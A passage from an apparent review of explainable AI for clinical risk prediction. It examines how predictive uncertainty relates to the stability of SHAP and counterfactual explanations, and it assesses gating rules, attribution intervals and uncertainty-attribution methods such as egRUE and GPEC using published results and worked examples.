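|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | −0.83 | −0.29 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Heart disease | −0.79 | −0.13 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Liver disease | −0.82 | −0.11 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Parkinson's disease | −0.89 | −0.69 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

Across all ten datasets, the neighbour measure's correlation with counterfactual distance ranged from −0.45 to −0.89. The ensemble measure's correlations were weaker, and on two datasets they were positive. The SHAP results averaged only five runs, compared with 100 for the counterfactuals, because SHAP is slow to compute. With the neighbour measure and no cases left out, three of the ten SHAP correlations were negative. Leaving out the cases with high epistemic uncertainty raised the correlation on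 eight datasets, with the largest rise on the wine data, from −0.31 to 0.52. With the ensemble measure, leaving out those cases raised the correlation on four datasets and lowered it on five.

The evidence that SHAP is less stable where outcomes are mixed is therefore moderate and depends on how one measures uncertainty. The counterfactual result appears stronger, but much of it follows from the method. If the seven nearest cases have mixed labels, the neighbour measure is high, and at least one of the seven already has a different label. The ensemble measure does not use those seven cases, which may be why its correlations are weaker.

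Zhu and colleagues also describe close counterfactuals as stable, but they measured only closeness. Where cases of both classes lie close together, a small change in the patient's record could make a different case the nearest. They also choose the counterfactual by its recorded label, so the model might not classify it differently from the patient. Suppose six of the seven nearest patients survived and one died. The model predicts survival, and the software presents the patient who died as the counterfactual, although the model might predict survival for that patient too. This could still be useful to patient A's doctor because it shows that someone very similar died, but it doesn't show what would change the prediction.

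Earlier work suggests another problem with switching. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a method that looks for counterfactuals with low aleatoric uncertainty, so that they clearly belong to the other class. But the case nearest to patient A will often be another patient whose outcome could have gone either way.

The evidence for rejecting explanations at high epistemic uncertainty is even weaker, although this is the central part of the proposal. Zhu and colleagues plot how many explanations different thresholds would reject and show the most uncertain case from each of two datasets. One is a glass sample whose prediction SHAP attributes mainly to barium content and refractive index. A plot of those two inputs shows the sample far from the training data. The other is an image from a handwritten-digit dataset,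 and its nearest counterfactual looks meaningless. Zhu and colleagues trained the digit classifier on only 2,000 of the 60,000 available images so that it would not perform too well. Both cases illustrate the argument well, but the study does not measure whether the rejected explanations were less stable than those it kept.

### What a gate gains and loses

A rule that withholds some explanations and shows the rest is often called a gate. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 200 of whom would get unstable explanations. Its gate withholds 300 explanations, including 140 of the unstable ones.

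| | Unstable | Stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 140 | 160 | 300 |
| Shown | 60 | 640 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Without the gate, 20% of the explanations that doctors see are unstable. With it, 60 out of 700 are, or 8.6%. The gate withholds 300 explanations, of which 140 are unstable and 160 are stable. If every unstable explanation does the same amount of harm and every stable one the same amount of good, the gate is worth having only when the harm from one unstable explanation is more than 160/140, or about 1.14, times the good from one stable explanation.

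A worse gate quickly becomes hard to justify. If it withheld 300 explanations but caught only 80 of the unstable ones, the unstable share would fall only from 20% to 17.1%, and the hospital would lose 220 stable explanations. The gate would then be justified only if an unstable explanation did more than 2.75 times as much harm as a stable one did good. Withholding explanations for 300 patients chosen at random would catch about 60 unstable ones and leave the share at 20%.

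Stradiotti and colleagues tested several gates in practice. They counted an explanation as poor if it was among the 10% least faithful or the 10% least stable, or if it conflicted with what was known about the task. They scored each gate from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means the gate ranks every good explanation above every poor one. A gate that only sorted patients into the two groups in the table above would score 0.75.

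The tests used a synthetic breast cancer dataset to predict whether a patient needs surgery, and brain recordings to tell whether someone was asleep. Withholding explanations for the least confident predictions scored 0.62 on the cancer data and 0.24 on the sleep data. The second score is much worse than guessing because the more confident sleep predictions tended to have poorer explanations. Withholding explanations for cases far from the training data scored 0.61 and 0.54. REX, which learns from examples of good and poor explanations, scored 0.67 and 0.77, so even a purpose-built gate was only about as good as the invented one.

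The result was similar when volunteers rated explanations of a football model that estimates whether a shot will become a goal. Confidence scored 0.46, distance from the training data 0.39 and REX 0.64.

These results are a reason not to use confidence to decide which predictions to explain, but they do not refute Zhu and colleagues. Confidence here meant distance from 50%, which does not distinguish patients like A from patients like B. Distance from the training data is closer to epistemic uncertainty, but it is a crude substitute, and an explanation could count as poor for reasons other than instability. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) reports a strong link between epistemic uncertainty and unstable explanations. Even a rule that withheld every unstable explanation would still allow explanations of confident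 but wrong predictions, and it might withhold explanations more often from some groups of patients than from others.

### A different meaning of "selective explanations"

The term "selective explanations" also refers to a method unrelated to uncertain predictions. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) sought to reduce the computation needed to produce attributions for large models. A developer can train a second network to estimate a case's SHAP values in a single step, but some of the estimates are inaccurate. Their method identifies the estimates that are probably inaccurate and improves them with extra computation, so every case still gets an explanation.

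They find the bad guesses in one of two ways. They train the guessing network 20 times from different random starting points and look for cases on which the 20 versions disagree, or they train another network to predict the size of the error. For a doubtful case, the software then runs a slower sampling method and combines the two results:

$$\text{final} = \lambda \cdot \text{fast guess} + (1-\lambda)\cdot \text{sampled value}.$$

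The weight on the fast guess, $\lambda$, is chosen from the errors in cases with similar uncertainty. If the fast guess for an input is 0.10, the sampled value is 0.20 and $\lambda$ is 0.3, the final attribution is $0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.7 \times 0.20 = 0.17$.

They tested the method on income records, news articles, restaurant and business reviews, and toxic text, but not on clinical data. On the income records, the average squared error of the fast guesses was 0.014. For the half that the method rated most reliable, it was below 0.003. The uncertainty here is about how accurately the explanation was calculated. Patient B's SHAP values might be easy to calculate exactly even though the model's estimate for B is unreliable, and this method would then have nothing to improve.

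### When doctors most want reasons

One objection to explaining only confident predictions is that doctors most want reasons in the hard cases. When the prognosis is clear, a list of factors adds little. Withholding explanations for uncertain predictions would therefore remove the ones doctors would use, leaving those they would ignore.

But a case can be hard for the doctor even when the model's prediction is confident. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed clinicians who worked with a model that estimates risk from videos of infants. The developers showed them predictions without explanations to find out what they would ask. The clinicians showed little interest when a prediction matched their own judgment. They became interested when they were slightly worried about an infant and the model's prediction of low risk seemed very certain. A rule that withholds explanations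 only for uncertain predictions would still provide one here. This is one case study, but it suggests that clinicians sometimes want explanations because they disagree with a confident prediction.

The objection is stronger when the doctor and the model are both unsure. The software can withhold the attributions and still report why it is unsure. It could give patient B's doctor the note about scarce training data suggested earlier, and tell patient A's doctor that there were many similar patients and about half of them died. The clinicians interviewed for *What Clinicians Want* (2019) wanted to know when a model is working and when it is limited, and these statements come closer to answering that than a list of attributions does.

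Software is less useful if it declines to make a prediction and gives no further information. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how a doctor should handle an indeterminate case differently from one with a low risk score. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases into types, for example by how much data is missing, so that the software could recommend more laboratory tests where they might help.

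This reply answers only part of the objection. A patient can look unlike the training data because the record contains a mistake, such as a lactate of 45 entered instead of 4.5. Attributions can help a doctor catch such errors, but a gate would hide the attributions because the record looks unusual. The software could avoid this problem by listing the values that fall outside the range of the training data. This only requires comparing the record with the training data, and the doctor could check the lactate without relying on an explanation of how the model made its prediction.

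## The view that every explanation should carry its own uncertainty

Software could show every explanation with a measure of its uncertainty and let the doctor decide how much weight to give it, instead of using a gate to show only those judged good enough. Salvi, Seoni and colleagues (2025) argue for this in healthcare in *Explainability and uncertainty*. They say users tend to see the numbers in an explanation as objective and precise, so an explanation without a margin of error encourages overconfidence. A SHAP chart that gives lactate a value of 0.15 looks the same whether retraining the model would leave that value unchanged or reverse its sign.

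Methods for including uncertainty in explanations fall into two families. One puts an interval around each attribution, and the other shows which inputs make the prediction for a given patient uncertain.

### Intervals for one trained model

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which Slack and colleagues introduced in 2021, are Bayesian versions of the weighted regressions behind LIME and Kernel SHAP. A Bayesian regression gives a probability distribution for each coefficient instead of a single number, and the range that holds the middle 95% of it is a 95% credible interval. In a standard regression of this kind, the centre and covariance of the distribution are

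$$\hat\phi = V Z^\top W f, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\phi) = \sigma^2 V, \qquad V = (Z^\top W Z + I)^{-1}.$$

$Z$ lists the altered copies in simplified form, $W$ holds their weights, and $f$ holds the black box's predictions for them. $I$ comes from a prior assumption that the coefficients are probably not very large. The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how far the predictions lie from the fitted line. The interval is therefore wide if the software used few copies or the line fits badly.

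Once there are enough copies, quadrupling their number roughly halves the width of the interval. If 100 copies give lactate an attribution of 0.15 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.25, then 10,000 copies would give an interval from about 0.14 to 0.16. This helps in deciding when to stop computing. But the interval shrinks even when the black box is strongly curved near the patient and a line describes it poorly, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the line fits the model well.

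Marx, Park and colleagues note in *But Are You Sure?* (2023) that Slack and colleagues' methods quantify uncertainty about a single trained model. For patient B, whose predicted risk ran from 10% to 90% across five models, lactate's interval of 0.14 to 0.16 would describe only the model the hospital happened to choose. Another of the five might give lactate 0.40, also with a narrow interval.

### Intervals across plausible models

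Marx and colleagues want the interval to cover the explanation of the best possible model, which nobody has. They say a trained model's own explanation is enough for checking that model but may not be enough for learning about the world. They point out that a flexible model could drastically change its prediction for a rare case without changing its other predictions, so its measured accuracy would barely change. Patient B may be such a case.

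They propose three ways to build the interval. The "frequentist" method considers every model whose average error on the training data is within a set tolerance of the lowest achievable. It then searches for the smallest and largest attributions that any of these models would give:

$$C = \Bigl\{\phi(f) : L_n(f) \le \min_{f'} L_n(f') + 2\epsilon_n \Bigr\}.$$

Here $L_n$ is the average error on $n$ training cases, $\phi(f)$ is the explanation of model $f$, and $\epsilon_n$ is a theoretical limit on how far that average can be from the model's true error.

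The Bayesian method starts with a prior, which is how plausible each model was before anyone saw the data. It draws many models in proportion to how plausible they are given the data, explains each one, and takes the middle 95% of the attributions. For neural networks, drawing models exactly in these proportions usually takes too much computation. The third method, based on conformal prediction, needs only the prior.

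1. The software draws a model from the prior.
2. It keeps the inputs of the real training cases but uses the drawn model to generate new outcomes for them.
3. It trains an ordinary model on these outcomes and measures how far its explanation is from that of the drawn model.
4. It repeats this, for example 100 times, and uses the distance that about 95% of the explanations stay within as the margin around the real model's explanation.

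Marx and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. They generated 100 datasets of 100 cases, each with three inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. They compared the methods with a "naive" interval, taken from the spread of attributions across 100 fitted linear models.

| Method | Intervals containing the true attribution | Average width |
|---|---|---|
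| Naive | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

The naive result is a warning for developers who would simply refit a model many times and report the spread. In a related example, the refitted models consistently gave too little importance to the one input that mattered, probably because the fitting method split the credit between that input and a near-duplicate every time. Repeating a biased procedure doesn't reveal the bias. Clinical records also contain many closely correlated inputs.

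The better intervals depend on assumptions that are hard to check in a hospital. The guarantees require the true model to be among those considered, and the Bayesian and conformal methods also need a reasonable prior. When Marx and colleagues used a prior with the wrong average, only 75% of the Bayesian intervals contained the true attribution, compared with 99% of the conformal intervals, which were slightly wider. The frequentist method needs no prior, but its intervals were about four times as wide as the others. An interval nearly 4 units wide would be almost useless to a doctor when the attribution is about 1.

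Other researchers get a set of models with less computation by varying one that already exists. Salvi and colleagues suggest Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network each time it runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) also combines methods for estimating a network's uncertainty with methods for explaining its predictions.

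A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, already contains a set of different models. Dubey, Anžel and colleagues (2025), in *UbiQTree*, repeatedly draw groups of trees from one forest, favouring the more accurate trees, and compute SHAP values for each group. They describe the uncertainty of a SHAP value with three quantities:

- **"Aleatoric" uncertainty** is the average variance among the trees within a group.
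- **"Epistemic" uncertainty** is the variance of the average SHAP value from one group to another.
- **"Entanglement"** measures whether groups with higher average SHAP values also have more variance among their trees.

The first label misleads a clinical reader. The variance comes from randomness in how the software builds trees, and averaging over more trees would remove most of its effect on the forest's explanation. This variance doesn't measure how often patients with the same data have different outcomes. Adding the entanglement figure to the other two also doesn't give a total variance, because the software computes it as the covariance of an average and a variance, which has different units from a variance.

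The epistemic part is closer to its usual meaning, since random forests normally train each tree on a different resample of the patients. But the settings affect it strongly. In one test with a forest of 100 trees, the published algorithm would put most of the weight in each draw on one or two trees. The spread would then measure how much single trees differ, which is more than the average of 100 trees would change after retraining. Since every tree comes from the same forest, the method can't detect disagreement with another type of model or a model from another hospital.

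Dubey and colleagues used intensive care records from MIMIC-III to classify hospital stays as short, medium or long. The number of transfers within the hospital had the largest average SHAP values, with a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.14 across draws. They suggest retraining a model when this standard deviation reaches 0.1. The forest exceeded that threshold, although it classified 94.7% of the test stays correctly. Transfers and clinical notes, another leading input, accumulate during a stay and partly reveal how long it has lasted, so these classifications were not prognoses made on admission.

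In a second test, on survival among 4,024 women with breast cancer, the standard deviations for the three leading inputs were only 0.031 to 0.034, and their direction was the same in at least 96% of cases. The inputs with the largest SHAP values still had the largest spread (correlation 0.79), which Dubey and colleagues see as a serious barrier to trust. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because the SHAP value of an input that every tree ignores cannot vary. A spread of 0.03 would also be much less worrying around an attribution of 0.30 than around one of 0.03.

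### Intervals from calibration

Calibrated Explanations takes its intervals from patients the model was not trained on. *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024) describes the original method and a faster version. For a yes-or-no outcome, the software uses Venn-Abers calibration, which sets aside some patients with known outcomes and fits a curve that converts the model's scores into observed frequencies. The curve can stay flat but can't fall as the score rises.

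To calibrate a new patient's score, the software adds the patient to this set and fits the curve twice, once as if the patient will have the event and once as if not. The two curves give an upper and a lower probability, which the software combines into one estimate:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{high}}}{1 - p_{\text{low}} + p_{\text{high}}}.$$

With probabilities of 0.42 and 0.56, for example, the estimate is 0.56/1.14, or 0.49. When many of the set-aside patients have similar scores, one extra patient hardly moves the curve, so the interval is narrow.

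To explain the prediction, the software changes one input at a time and calibrates the altered records in the same way. Suppose changing lactate gives an average estimate of 0.34, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.44. Lactate's weight is then 0.49 − 0.34 = 0.15, and subtracting the two ends of the interval from 0.49 gives a range from 0.05 to 0.20. This calculation treats the original 0.49 as exact, although it also had an interval.

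The method measures how well the set-aside patients determine the calibrated risk at a given score. It doesn't retrain the model, and the only patient detail that affects the calibration is the score. If the hospital's model gave patients A and B the same score, they would get the same interval around their risk, even if other models disagreed widely about B. The intervals for their inputs could still differ, because changing their records could produce different scores.

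The faster version alters the set-aside patients' records in advance instead of altering each new record. Across 25 datasets, including ones on diabetes, hepatitis and heart disease, it cut the average time per explanation from 0.22 seconds to 0.002 seconds. The intervals still measure only calibration error.

### Reading an interval for one patient

Suppose a SHAP chart gives lactate an attribution of 0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.35. The best estimate is that lactate raised the predicted risk by 15 percentage points, but the effect may be anywhere from a 5-point decrease to a 35-point increase. If age has an attribution of 0.25 with an equally wide interval, a doctor has little basis for saying which of the two mattered more.

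Lactate may have been important even though its interval includes zero. If this is a credible interval from a bell-shaped distribution, the probability that lactate raised the prediction is about 93%. A chart that hid every attribution whose interval included zero would omit lactate.

The attribution for lactate can range from −0.05 to 0.35 without changing the patient's predicted risk, so the interval does not mean that the risk could be 20 points higher or lower. If a single model gives this patient a risk of 0.50 and the average risk is 0.10, the attributions must add up to 0.40. With only two inputs, an attribution of −0.05 for lactate requires 0.45 for age, and 0.35 for lactate requires 0.05 for age. A doctor who added the two upper ends would get 0.80, which is wrong because the two values cannot occur in the same explanation.

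How to respond to the interval depends on where it came from.

| Source of the interval | Why it might be this wide | What could narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| BayesLIME or BayesSHAP | The software used too few altered copies, or the line fits badly | More copies |
| Marx and colleagues' methods | Plausible models give lactate different amounts of credit | More training patients, or better prior knowledge |
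| UbiQTree | Trees within the forest give lactate different amounts of credit | More or better training data |
| Calibrated Explanations | Too few set-aside patients had similar scores | More patients for calibration |

A chart that shows an uncertainty interval should also name the method used to estimate it. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that different techniques often give inconsistent estimates of uncertainty and that clinicians can find them hard to interpret. A doctor who sees only "−0.05 to 0.35" can't tell whether narrowing the interval would require another minute of computation or data on another thousand patients.

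None of these intervals shows whether the blood sample was reliable or whether lowering the patient's lactate would help. Marx and colleagues caution that even the explanation of the true data-generating process generally has no causal meaning.

### Explaining why a patient is hard to predict

An interval around lactate's contribution shows the doctor how uncertain that one reason is, but not why the whole prediction is uncertain. *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* describes the usual options when a model is very uncertain about a case. The user can set the model aside, if there is an alternative, or accept the greater risk. If the software explained the uncertainty, the user could also see which factors contributed to it.

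*Getting a CLUE*, by Antorán and colleagues, introduced an early attempt to do this. Their method, CLUE, works like a counterfactual explanation, but it generates a similar case about which the model would be more certain. For the earlier patient whose lactate of 12 was higher than any in the training data, CLUE might generate a nearly identical record with a lactate of 7. The difference would suggest that lactate was a source of the uncertainty.

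CLUE's explanation can only be as good as the uncertainty measure it tries to reduce. If that measure misses disagreement among models, CLUE can't explain it. CLUE also needs a second, generative model to produce the new record, which adds another possible source of error. The new record might give a lactate of 7 because that value lowers the model's uncertainty, even though the patient's real lactate is different.

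In *Position Paper*, Fan (2025) argues that medical AI should routinely combine explanations with estimates of uncertainty. A surgeon may want to know whether a model is uncertain because it had too little data on some groups of patients, because the image is flawed, or because of the model itself, and can't tell this from a single confidence score. Fan adds that clinicians working under time pressure may need intervals, while patients need an account they can understand that doesn't alarm them unnecessarily.

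Fan builds on Han and colleagues' classification of medical uncertainty by its source, the aspect of care it affects and who experiences it. The classification lists three sources: randomness in biology, gaps in knowledge, and ambiguity, as when radiologists disagree about the same image. Fan matches the first two to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in AI and replaces ambiguity with patients who differ from the training data. Such differences are an important source of error, but they are not the same as conflicting evidence about one patient, so Fan's scheme has no counterpart to ambiguity.

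### Dividing the uncertainty among the inputs

Fan also helped develop egRUE, which Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) describe in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*. They are due to present it at a data mining conference in Shenyang in November 2026.

The method starts with a neural network that compresses a patient's record into a few internal features and makes its prediction from them. A second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the original record from those features. It learned to do this on the training patients, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the new patient is unlike them. egRUE gives more weight to errors in the inputs that mattered most for the prediction:

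$$\sigma(x) = \sum_j \omega_j\,|x_j - \hat{x}_j|, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_k |\phi_k|}.$$

Here $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstructed value of input $j$, and $\phi_j$ is the input's attribution from the expected gradients method. Each term in the sum is that input's share of the uncertainty. Suppose the reconstruction errors are 0.8 for lactate, 0.3 for age and 0.9 for heart rate, and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The shares are 0.48, 0.09 and 0.09. Heart rate has the largest error but a small share because the prediction hardly depends on it.

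In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the network wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank alcohol. The prediction's total uncertainty was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the yes-or-no input for smoking. An oncologist who saw this said the input was not enough, because one would need to know how much the man smoked.

Wang and colleagues suggest that such a list could help doctors decide which tests to order first. The example makes this plausible, but their main experiments don't examine whether ordering those tests would reduce the uncertainty. A large share only shows that an influential value was hard to reconstruct. If the value is correct, measuring it again will give the same result. The most useful test might also be one that the model doesn't use, and egRUE assigns shares only to the model's inputs.

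The method also captures little aleatoric uncertainty. The decoder could reconstruct patient A's record almost perfectly, because many training patients were similar, so A could get a low score despite a 50% risk. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a well-trained model with invertible layers, the prediction error always lies between two fixed multiples of the score. A perfectly reconstructed patient would then have no prediction error. That is impossible when patients with identical records have different outcomes, so the result can't hold for patients like A.

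They tested egRUE on four datasets, all for diagnosis rather than prognosis. The table shows how strongly egRUE's score correlated with the size of the prediction error, and how well the score separated wrong predictions from correct ones. On the second measure, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Records | Correlation with error | Separating wrong from correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 17,464 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
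| Colorectal cancer | 20,689 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Blood cell images | 17,092 | 0.55 | 0.93 |

The two cancer datasets most resemble ordinary risk scores, because their inputs include age, smoking and diet. On these, the entropy of the prediction did about as well as egRUE, although it requires no decoder. Its correlation with the error was 0.68 for lung cancer and 0.70 for colorectal cancer, and it separated wrong predictions from correct ones about equally well. But entropy gives only the total uncertainty, while egRUE also divides it among the inputs.

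Wang and colleagues emphasise egRUE's gains of 151% to 330% over ensembles of networks in correlation with error. The 330% comes from comparing 0.602 with −0.262 on the colorectal data, and a percentage improvement on a negative number means very little. The results for unfamiliar images are more convincing. egRUE scored 0.96 at distinguishing the original retinal scans from scans of the same conditions from another source, and the next best method scored 0.74. This result makes sense because egRUE mainly measures how much a case differs from the training data.

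To check the shares, Wang and colleagues removed the inputs that egRUE ranked as most uncertain from the colorectal data and retrained the network. The network generally kept more of its accuracy than when they instead removed the inputs with the largest unweighted reconstruction errors. This supports the weighting, but it doesn't show that the ranking is right for an individual patient.

### Tests with clinicians

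The experiments on attribution intervals described here did not involve doctors' decisions. Marx and colleagues used simulated data, handwritten digits and public datasets on subjects such as wine and cars. Dubey and colleagues used patient records but measured how much the SHAP values varied. Löfström and colleagues compared methods on computing time and how consistent the explanations were.

Wang and colleagues tested egRUE with clinicians in a small study of diagnosis. Five medical experts each looked at nine images of blood cells. They first saw each image with the network's prediction and uncertainty score, and said how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw which parts of the image had made the network uncertain, and said whether this changed their confidence.

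Six of the nine predictions were wrong. Before seeing the explanations, the experts agreed with a wrong prediction in 12 of 30 responses, so the uncertainty score alone did not prevent over-reliance. The explanations tended to raise the experts' confidence in correct predictions with low uncertainty and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. However, no comparison group looked at the images again without an explanation, so some of the change may have come from the extra time.

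The effect was mixed for the three wrong predictions with low uncertainty, which are the most dangerous kind. In 4 of the 15 responses, the explanation made the expert more confident in a wrong prediction. Each time, the expert said that the network's sources of uncertainty matched their own.

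## Whether uncertain predictions get worse explanations

A hospital that withholds explanations from patients with uncertain predictions assumes that their explanations would be worse. Arithmetic alone supports this assumption for one kind of instability. If retraining a model changes a patient's predicted risk but not the average, as with patient B earlier, the SHAP attributions must add up to a different total. Their order might stay the same, because they could all grow in proportion, but at least one value must change.

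The doctor, however, sees one trained model. It is much less clear that this model's explanations are less stable or less faithful for patients whose predictions are uncertain, and most of the evidence comes from outside medicine.

### Why the link is plausible but not guaranteed

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that SHAP values can be stable across a group of similar cases only if the model's predictions are stable there too. If attribution $i$ never differs by more than $\varepsilon_i$ between two cases $x$ and $x'$ in the group, additivity gives

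$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_d.$$

So if the predicted risk jumps between two nearly identical patients, at least one attribution must jump as well. But attributions can also differ between two patients with the same predicted risk, for example if lactate's attribution is 0.05 higher and age's is 0.05 lower in one patient than in the other.

In a logistic regression explained on the log-odds scale, with marginal averaging, a small error in the lactate reading changes lactate's attribution by the same amount in a patient at 50% risk as in a patient at 2%. The change is also the same in a patient whose lactate is far outside the training data. Noise in the record would hardly affect that patient's explanation, but another training sample might have produced a very different coefficient, and therefore a different explanation.

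How noisy an explanation is depends on the shape of the model near the patient. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* with two invented patients who have similar cholesterol and sodium intake and get the same diagnosis. The model's decision boundary, the line where its output is exactly one half, winds between high and low values near both patients, so cholesterol is rated the more important factor for one and sodium for the other. Smoothing the boundary gives both patients the same leading factor.

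Their method, GPEC, turns this idea into an uncertainty score. It samples points on the boundary and measures the distance $d$ between pairs of points along the boundary rather than straight across. It converts each distance into a similarity,

$$k(m, m') = \exp\bigl[-\lambda\, d(m, m')\bigr],$$

and gives most weight to the boundary points closest to the two cases it is comparing. A winding boundary makes the distances longer, so the explanation of one case counts as weaker evidence about the explanation of its neighbour. The score for a new case is high when few explained cases are similar to it in this sense. It can also include the random error of the explanation method itself.

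Hill and colleagues prove that bending a boundary made of flat pieces lowers the similarity if the weighting towards nearby boundary points is weak enough. They also simplified models by penalising large decision trees. With the strongest penalty, the average GPEC score fell by 26% on census records, 56% on records of online shoppers and 91% on German credit records. The BayesSHAP intervals barely changed. This is good evidence that the GPEC score responds to complexity, which BayesSHAP misses, but the test did not measure whether the explanations with high scores changed the most.

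A prediction can be uncertain even where the model's decision boundary is simple. A patient with a predicted risk of exactly 50% can be on a straight boundary and get a stable explanation. And if a hospital treats patients at a predicted risk of 10%, the boundary at 50% may have little to do with any decision.

### Adding noise to wine, beans and rice

Mikriukov and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether uncertain predictions get worse explanations. None of their four main datasets is clinical. The tasks are to separate better wines from worse ones by their chemistry (Wine Quality), identify varieties of beans and rice from measurements of the beans and grains (Dry Bean and Rice), and predict where proteins are located in a bacterium (Ecoli). Mikriukov and colleagues trained five types of model on each dataset: logistic regression, a random forest, a neural network and two kinds of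 boosted trees (LightGBM and CatBoost).

The measure of epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the predicted probability across versions of a model. For logistic regression, the versions were models fitted to 20 bootstrap samples. For the neural network, they were 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off, and for the random forest, they were its 100 trees. The boosted models had no equivalent that was quick to compute, so a separate random forest provided their uncertainty estimates.

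To measure stability, they explained a case, added noise to its inputs and explained it again. They ranked the inputs by the size of their attributions both times and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\binom{d}{2}}.$$

$C$ is the number of pairs of inputs that keep their order, and $D$ is the number that swap. A grain of rice has seven inputs and therefore 21 pairs. If three pairs swap, $\tau$ is 15/21, or about 0.71. Swaps at the top and bottom of the list count equally. The measure also ignores signs, so $\tau$ would not change if lactate went from a reason for alarm to a reason for reassurance and the size of its attribution stayed the same.

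In the first experiment, the researchers took up to 100 test cases per dataset and increased the noise in steps. They added random errors to the inputs, deleted up to half the values and filled the gaps with medians, or swapped up to a quarter of the values between cases. They also attacked the neural network with small changes designed to mislead it. At each noise level they calculated the average stability and average uncertainty, and correlated the two across levels. Most correlations were below −0.6, their cut-off for a strong link. Swapping values between cases often gave weaker correlations, as did the small Ecoli dataset. In a similar test on photographs of tomato leaves, the correlation was −1.0 for both explanation methods.

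These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Adding noise makes a case less like the training data, which raises the uncertainty, and also moves the explanation further from the original. Suppose that as noise increased, every case in a dataset became equally uncertain and every explanation equally unstable. The correlation across noise levels would be −1, even though uncertain cases would have no worse explanations than confident ones at any given level. With seven noise levels, a perfect correlation requires only that average uncertainty rise at every step while average explanation stability falls.

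### Comparing cases at the same noise level

The second experiment largely avoids this problem. Mikriukov and colleagues measured the forest's uncertainty on the clean inputs and sorted the test cases into three equal groups of low, medium and high uncertainty. They drew 50 cases from each group and added the same three levels of noise to all of them, with a standard deviation equal to 1%, 5% or 10% of each input's standard deviation. They repeated this with ten random draws of noise. The Ecoli dataset was too small to include.

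SHAP explanations were most stable in the low-uncertainty group, somewhat less stable in the medium group and much less stable in the high group, on all three remaining datasets and at every noise level. Every group received the same amount of noise, so the noise can't explain this difference. This pattern is the best evidence available that uncertain predictions get less stable explanations.

It does not show which kind of uncertainty is responsible. The trees in this forest could be up to 15 levels deep, and trees that deep often end in leaves where nearly all the training cases have the same label. Each tree then predicts something close to 0 or 1. If every tree did so, the variance across trees would be

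$$\bar p\,(1 - \bar p),$$

where $\bar p$ is the forest's average prediction. This depends only on how close the prediction is to 50%. The earlier patient A, whose 50% risk rested on thousands of similar patients, could get the maximum score of 0.25, because half the trees might have ended on a patient who died and half on one who survived. The average variance was 0.083 on Wine, where tasters' subjective scores make the labels noisy, compared with 0.026 on Rice and 0.008 on Bean. Mikriukov and colleagues themselves suggest that noise in the data dominates the uncertainty on Wine. So the experiment may show that explanations are less stable near 50%, whatever the reason for the uncertainty, and it can't tell a doctor whether A or B would get the worse one.

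Additivity is another reason for caution about hospitals. When a prediction is close to the average, the attributions may all be small, so a little noise is enough to reorder them. This affects cases near 50% if two classes are about equally common, but if only 10% of patients die, it affects those with a predicted risk near 10%, even though these are fairly confident predictions of survival.

### What withholding the uncertain cases achieved

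Mikriukov and colleagues then mixed the noise levels, because a user normally doesn't know how noisy a record is. They took 500 test cases at each of ten noise levels, or 5,000 results per dataset, and called an explanation stable if its average $\tau$ was at least 0.7. The table shows what share of the remaining explanations were stable after they withheld the most uncertain cases. The first row follows from the others and is not in their results.

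| Share withheld | Wine | Bean | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (implied) | about 65% | about 81% | about 88% |
| 10% | 64.8% | 89.0% | 93.7% |
| 30% | 68.7% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 73.5% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 70% | 78.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 93.2% | 100% | 100% |

With half the cases withheld, almost all the remaining explanations on the Bean and Rice datasets were stable. Most explanations were already stable before that, so the stable share rose by only about 19 percentage points on Bean and 12 on Rice. On Wine it rose by 9 points, and more than a quarter of the remaining explanations were still unstable.

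The published figures also imply that only about 11% of explanations for the most uncertain tenth of cases were stable on Bean, and 33% on Rice. On Wine, 62% were stable, close to the 65% for the whole dataset and better than the 51% for the next most uncertain fifth. Withholding the most uncertain tenth of the wines was therefore hardly better than withholding a tenth at random.

Of the three datasets, Wine probably resembles prognosis most, because wines with the same chemistry get different marks, just as patients with the same records often have different outcomes. Bean and rice varieties differ physically, and the forest identified them with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 0.92, compared with 0.81 on Wine. Uncertainty was also spread more evenly across the wines, so it was less useful for telling good explanations from bad.

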